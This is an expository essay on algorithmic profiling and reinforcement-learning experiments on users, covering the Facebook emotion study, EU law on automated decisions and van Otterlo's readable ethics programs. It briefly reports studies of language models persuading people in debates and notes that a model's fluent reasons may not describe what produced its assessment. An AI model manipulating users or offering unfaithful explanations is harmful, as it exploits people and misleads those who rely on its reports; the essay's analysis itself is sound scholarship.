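The two authors themselves exclude profiles that lack a sound empirical basis or rely on proxies for historically disadvantaged groups, and they consider mistakes especially serious in criminal justice. They also note that not everyone takes part equally in big data profiling, since a company can profile millions of customers who have no comparable means of profiling the company.

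### From predicting people to experimenting on them

So far the profiler has only watched. Reinforcement learning, van Otterlo's own field, lets a system learn by acting. Suppose an app wants a user to come back in the evening, and can send her either news about her friends or a discount. It starts with an estimate of 0.20 for the chance that each message works. One evening it sends the news and she opens the app, which counts as a reward of 1. The app moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result:

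0.20 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.28

The next evening she ignores the same message, so the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.28 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.28) = 0.252. The app usually sends the message with the higher estimate, but occasionally tries the other one in case it works better. More elaborate versions also take later rewards into account, so a message that works tonight but drives her away next month gets a low value.

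The news about her friends may work because she is lonely, but the app never needs to infer that. It can use her responses to exploit a weakness that no one has identified, so hiding her loneliness from a profiler would not protect her here.

Van Otterlo took up this subject in a 2014 article, "Automated Experimentation in Walden 3.0: the next step in profiling, predicting ...". The title refers to *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B.F. Skinner, who believed that people could be conditioned like any other animal. In his experiments, he rewarded an animal in a box for particular actions, and it came to repeat them. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of that research. The novel describes a community that trains its members from birth to be altruistic. The members leave control of their environment to the people who write and manage a "Code", and vote in outside elections as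 the planners direct, according to Utopia or Dystopia's *How we all got trapped in a Skinner Box* (2017).

Skinner meant this as a utopia. Van Otterlo later said he had used it to warn of a behaviourally conditioned society that algorithms make technically possible. Schulz (2022), in *Technocracy and freedom*, places the novel in a tradition of technocratic utopias going back to Thomas More, so the wish to steer people by technical means is much older than the software. The comparison is imperfect because Skinner's planners share one idea of the good life, while today's platforms compete with one another and mostly want sales or attention. The platforms have less control than the planners, but also less reason to care whether the conditioning is good for anyone.

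In his 2018 essay van Otterlo describes this as a double optimisation, using Pokémon Go as an example. The game rewards players with creatures that appear at particular places, and the players' behaviour earns money for its maker. Players had walked 144 billion steps by 2017, which was probably good for many of them, but they also overran a Dutch beach and annoyed nearby residents. Whoever defines the reward decides what counts as a good result. An algorithm that maximises the average reward may also steer some people towards outcomes that are bad for them, because other people's gains can offset their losses in the average.

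Greene, Shmueli and Ray observe in *Taking the Person Seriously* that commercial platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning to run autonomous experiments on users. Van Otterlo's examples include advertisers that try different advertisements and learn from the clicks, and Netflix, which mixes some fairly random suggestions with its personalised ones to see what happens. Much of this is harmless, and some of it improves the service.

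The most notorious experiment, published in 2014, used a cruder method without such learning. Researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of hundreds of thousands of Facebook users and counted the emotional words in the users' own later posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less positively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. Van Otterlo later wrote that Facebook had changed the moods and voting behaviour of millions of people at once. That overstates the results of the emotion experiment, because the researchers measured words instead of moods and found very small differences.

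The public was furious anyway. Stark (2018), in *Algorithmic Psychometrics*, attributes the anger to Facebook having made its users into experimental subjects and having interfered with their emotions, which people regard as especially private. Neither complaint depends on the size of the effect, since a person may reasonably object to an attempt to manipulate her even if it fails.

### Whether profiling works well enough to threaten autonomy

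The larger warning depends a good deal on whether such attempts succeed. If likes predict personality as weakly as the early studies found, messages built on those predictions may hardly persuade anyone. Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it received facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, and about as persuasive when it didn't. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to their readers were no more persuasive overall than its untailored ones. In much larger experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues had tens of thousands of people talk with a range of models. Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive,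 while training or instructing them to be persuasive had a far larger effect.

The larger experiments deserve more weight, and they count against the idea that a company with someone's profile can talk her into almost anything. A good argument may persuade most people for the same reasons. However, these experiments mostly tested short encounters, so they provide little evidence about a system that adjusts to the same person every evening for a year, as the app in the example does.

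Small effects can also matter when a system reaches many people. If personalisation changed the decision of half a percent of ten million people, it would change 50,000 decisions, even though hardly any of the ten million could claim that somebody had manipulated them. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar similarly argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger against the whole structure than against single interactions.

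Companies can also influence people without persuading them, by changing their options. Kohl and Eisler describe a lender that infers from someone's searches that she is desperate for a loan and offers her a higher interest rate. Online labour platforms have similar power over the people who find work through them. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes a 2023 study by Hatim Rahman and colleagues of platforms that experimented with how they scored freelancers' work, how they listed their skills and how freelancers could interact with clients. The changes affected the workers' ratings and how much work they received. Van Otterlo asks whether digital experiments call for new forms of informed consent. Consent would mean little for a freelancer who depends on such a platform unless she could refuse the experiment and still get work.

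## How a person can understand and contest a profile

The freelancer whose platform changes how it scores her can contest the change only if she finds out about it, understands how it affected her and can make someone respond. Van Otterlo's fellow contributors to the 2013 book disagreed about which of these steps she most needs help with. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the EU's main privacy law, was then still a draft.

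### Systems that never ask for reasons

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, gives the most pessimistic account. She calls profiling "data behaviourism" because it predicts what people will do without considering their motives or anything they say about themselves. A law threatens people with punishment, but they can still disobey it, and a judge will then ask them why. A profiling system instead changes what people see or can do before they act. If a website never shows someone an offer, they have nothing to disobey and nobody asks them to explain themselves.

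For Rouvroy, having to account for oneself may seem a burden, but it also lets a person give reasons, dispute a category or turn out to be different from what others expected. She defends the slowness of courts because it leaves time for argument. She doesn't object to numbers as such. When people negotiate how to measure a hospital's performance, for example, they can argue about the measure, and she finds this compatible with due process.

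Rouvroy's argument concerns the step at which an organisation applies a profile, so it would hold even if every prediction were right. It explains why a person deserves a hearing, but it doesn't secure one. She is less convincing when she says that profiles go untested because whatever happens next becomes data that refine the system. A wrong prediction is still wrong after the system has learned from it, and anyone who has the outcomes can count the errors. The doctors who rejected the pneumonia model tested it against what they knew about hospitals.

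### Opening up the decision

In *On decision transparency*, Koops (2013) starts from how little control people have over their data. He cites an estimate that the average Dutch citizen appears in 250 to 500 databases, and admits that he, a privacy scholar, has no idea what they contain about him. A right to correct data helps with a misspelled name, but not when a system draws a wrong conclusion from accurate data taken out of context. Koops would therefore put less effort into controlling data collection and more into the decisions made at the end of the process. People should learn which data led to a decision about them and how.

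His example is a Greek restaurant owner who wants to sell food in the street during a festival. A head of state is coming, and the city refuses the owner a licence because its risk assessment, which combines police, financial and other records, marks him as a security risk. If officials trace this to a twenty-year-old conviction for possessing drugs, he can reply that the conviction has nothing to do with the visitor's safety. For online advertising, Koops suggests a clickable "profiling flag" that shows which of the user's data and which group profiles selected the advertisement.

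He doubts that officials could trace the result in this way if a self-learning system combined many factors. For such systems, he would rely on independent auditors. Drawing on David Heald's work on transparency, he argues that disclosure is effective only if somebody can process and use the information. A consumer organisation or a regulator may be better at this than the person concerned. Jaap-Henk Hoepman later worried that organisations could otherwise use transparency as a cover-up, by disclosing information that nobody is able to examine.

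The proposal also requires a decision that someone can examine. Profiling may affect a person without producing a single decision of this kind. Police who track number plates may stop one driver more often than others, and an app that sends a user messages every evening never refuses her anything.

### Knowing in advance how a system will react

An explanation after the decision comes too late for someone who would have acted differently if she had known. In *Profile transparency by design?*, Hildebrandt therefore argues that people should be able to foresee how profiling will affect them. She draws on the sociological idea of double contingency, in which two people each have to anticipate what the other expects. A job applicant can imagine what an interviewer hopes to see and dress accordingly. She can't do this with a system that predicts her behaviour when she has no idea how it profiles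 her. Hildebrandt wants to build transparency about profiles into the digital infrastructure, so that people have it before anyone applies a profile to them.

She later added "counter-profiling", which means mining data about how profilers behave. In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, Delacroix and Veale (2019) point out that people can do this collectively, for example by pooling the answers to many access requests to work out how a scoring system treats different applicants.

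Hildebrandt accepts that transparency can never be complete. A profile may also stop working once people understand it, as with the coupon. Delacroix and Veale raise a deeper problem that transparency would not solve. They describe an Amazon patent in which a voice assistant offers a recipe for chicken soup to a woman who seems ill or upset. They argue that if technology removes every irritation before she has thought about it, she loses occasions to work out what she feels and who she wants to be.

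### Adding false data

In a related paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum propose a way to resist profiling at its first step, the recording of data. They argue that people can't practically refuse to supply data, because too many essential transactions require it. People can instead practise obfuscation, producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse whoever collects it or to make it harder to sort good data from bad. For example, a browser extension might run random searches alongside the user's own.

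In the earlier example with 1,000 people, the company's second clue applied to 80 percent of people with the trait and 20 percent of the others. If software created the clue at random for half of the people who would not otherwise show it, the clue would apply to 90 percent of people with the trait and 60 percent of the others, so its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5. For someone who fits the first pattern and also shows the clue, the company's estimate would then rise from 40 percent to 50 percent instead of 73 percent.

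This requires many people to take part. If one woman does it alone, the company will go on treating the clue as strong evidence, and she may raise its estimate of the chance that she has the trait to 73 percent, although she doesn't have it. Howe, in *Surveillance Countermeasures*, says that a service may be able to filter out one user's false requests, but that filtering out those of tens of thousands of users is far more difficult.

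Obfuscation does little about records that other people keep, such as hospital files, and it doesn't give a person an explanation of a profile or a chance to contest it. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes it as at most a second-best kind of privacy, inferior to rules that make data processing safe. Powerful organisations can also use obfuscation. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, mentions car-sharing companies that placed fake orders with rival services.

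### What the GDPR offers

EU law has since moved some way towards Koops's approach. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, finances, health, interests or movements. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A company that learns a group profile from anonymous data isn't yet profiling anybody under this definition, even though the profile, including any mistake in it, already exists.

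Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation for the data it holds about her. If the organisation makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

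Offering someone a coupon probably doesn't affect them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Refusing them a loan does, but a bank might avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision. Koops had already warned that the draft would miss many kinds of profiling for this reason.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, mention an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not. Sandra Wachter and two co-authors doubted that such a right existed or was feasible.

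### Two court cases about credit scores

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

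In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. On the reading proposed by SCHUFA, the credit agency, nobody would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated. The ruling closed that gap, but its test depends on how the lender uses the score. Calculating the same score could count as a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but not if the bank weighs it against many other factors.

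In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court ruled that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much she may see.

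This largely resolves Wachter's legal doubt for solely automated decisions. Koops wanted to go further and require companies to explain such decisions without being asked.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. One of its bans, in force since February 2025, forbids using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of her personality. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and pricing life insurance. A listed system may escape the high-risk rules if it performs only a minor task, but not if it profiles people. Organisations that use listed systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the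 decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, so it covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

People will have to wait for most of these protections. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the two institutions agreed to move the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes that they intended to adopt the agreement formally before the original date. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so the change seems to delay it too.

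A separate part of the digital omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. The law firm Steptoe expected it to "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. Under the Commission's text, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The campaign group Liberties warned that the proposal would also make it harder for people to access their data. This matters for counter-profiling because Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

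None of this had become law by early December 2026, so Articles 4(4), 15 and 22 remain unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise had dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027, and the two sides can start negotiating only after that.

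### Whether an explanation can be both faithful and understandable

Suppose a phone company accepts applicants who have at least 50 points. An applicant starts with 45 points and gains one for each month at her current address, up to 24. She loses 15 points if she has lived there for less than a year and many people in her postcode have unpaid bills. A woman who moved to such a postcode ten months ago has 45 + 10 − 15 = 40 points, so the company turns her down.

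The company could explain that each extra month adds a point. This is easy to understand and true almost everywhere in the model, but not in her case. It implies that she has to wait ten months, when she has to wait only two, because the penalty then disappears and she has 45 + 12 = 57 points.

The kind of explanation the Court suggested works better. The company can truthfully tell her that she would have got the contract with two more months at her address, or with a different postcode, which would have given her 55 points. The second answer gives her much better grounds for a complaint, especially if the postcode stands in for ethnic origin. If the company is allowed to choose, it will presumably give her the first.

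Here the company could publish the whole model. That wouldn't help with a network that combines hundreds of features, because nobody could follow a complete and faithful description of it. According to Delacroix and Veale, tools for explaining such models often build a simpler model that approximates the original around one decision, or test how sensitive the result is to changes in the data. An explanation that is accurate for one applicant can be misleading for the next. A large language model can give fluent reasons for its assessment of someone, but those reasons may not describe what produced it.

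An explanation can therefore be both faithful and understandable if it answers a narrow question or if the model is simple. That is a good reason to insist on simple models for serious decisions, unless a complex one is considerably more accurate. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines other objections to full transparency. It can expose the people in the data, help applicants game the system and make companies lose a competitive advantage. These are reasons not to publish everything, but they are much weaker objections to telling one person why a company turned her down.

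### Van Otterlo's readable programs

People would need fewer explanations afterwards if they could read the important parts of a system from the start. With this in mind, *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (van Otterlo, 2018) proposes translating professional codes of ethics into programs that guide a learning system. Van Otterlo sees hidden biases as the main source of ethical problems with algorithms, and a code of ethics as a bias that everybody can read.

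Each program lists the possible actions, the probabilistic rules that connect them to outcomes, and a reward for each outcome. The computer then works out which action has the highest expected reward. Developers can adjust the probabilities with machine learning, while the rules stay readable.

In one of van Otterlo's examples, an archive uses a program to decide which of four researchers may be the first to publish a document about Area 51 and which may publish one about stamps. The Area 51 document is worth 100 points if it has an impact, and the stamps document is worth 1. The program assigns often-cited researchers a 0.9 probability of having authority and others 0.2, and a large social network also helps. It gives the Area 51 document to Carol, who has a large network, and the stamps document to Ann, who is often cited. After learning from eleven past cases, it gives the Area 51 document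 to Dan, who is also often cited, and Ann keeps the stamps document.

Learning also raised the probability that a rarely cited researcher is an authority from 0.2 to almost 1, although no rarely cited researcher in the examples had made an impact. Van Otterlo cautions that the numbers are only illustrative because there are so few data. But anyone who reads the program can spot this probability and object to it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

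The rewards are more difficult because someone has to choose them. Another of his programs controls a car that must either hit a wall and kill its passenger, which scores −30 points, or run over three pedestrians at −10 each and a baby at −20. The car hits the wall, since −30 is better than −50. If the programmer had entered −60 for the passenger, the car would have run over the pedestrians and the baby.

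Real codes of ethics contain no such numbers. Under one code, archivists should give everyone access while respecting the law and the rights of the people involved, but the code doesn't specify how much weight to give privacy relative to access. Van Otterlo acknowledges that developers would have to decide which code to use, how to turn its vague language into exact logic and whether a single scale can measure every outcome.

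Van Otterlo's archive program shows how much depends on these choices. He presents it as a way to handle a dilemma about equal access, yet it rewards impact, which favours researchers who already have an audience. Bob, who has few citations and a small network, gets nothing before or after the program learns. Bob can read exactly why, but to change the result he would have to persuade whoever wrote the program to make it reward something else.
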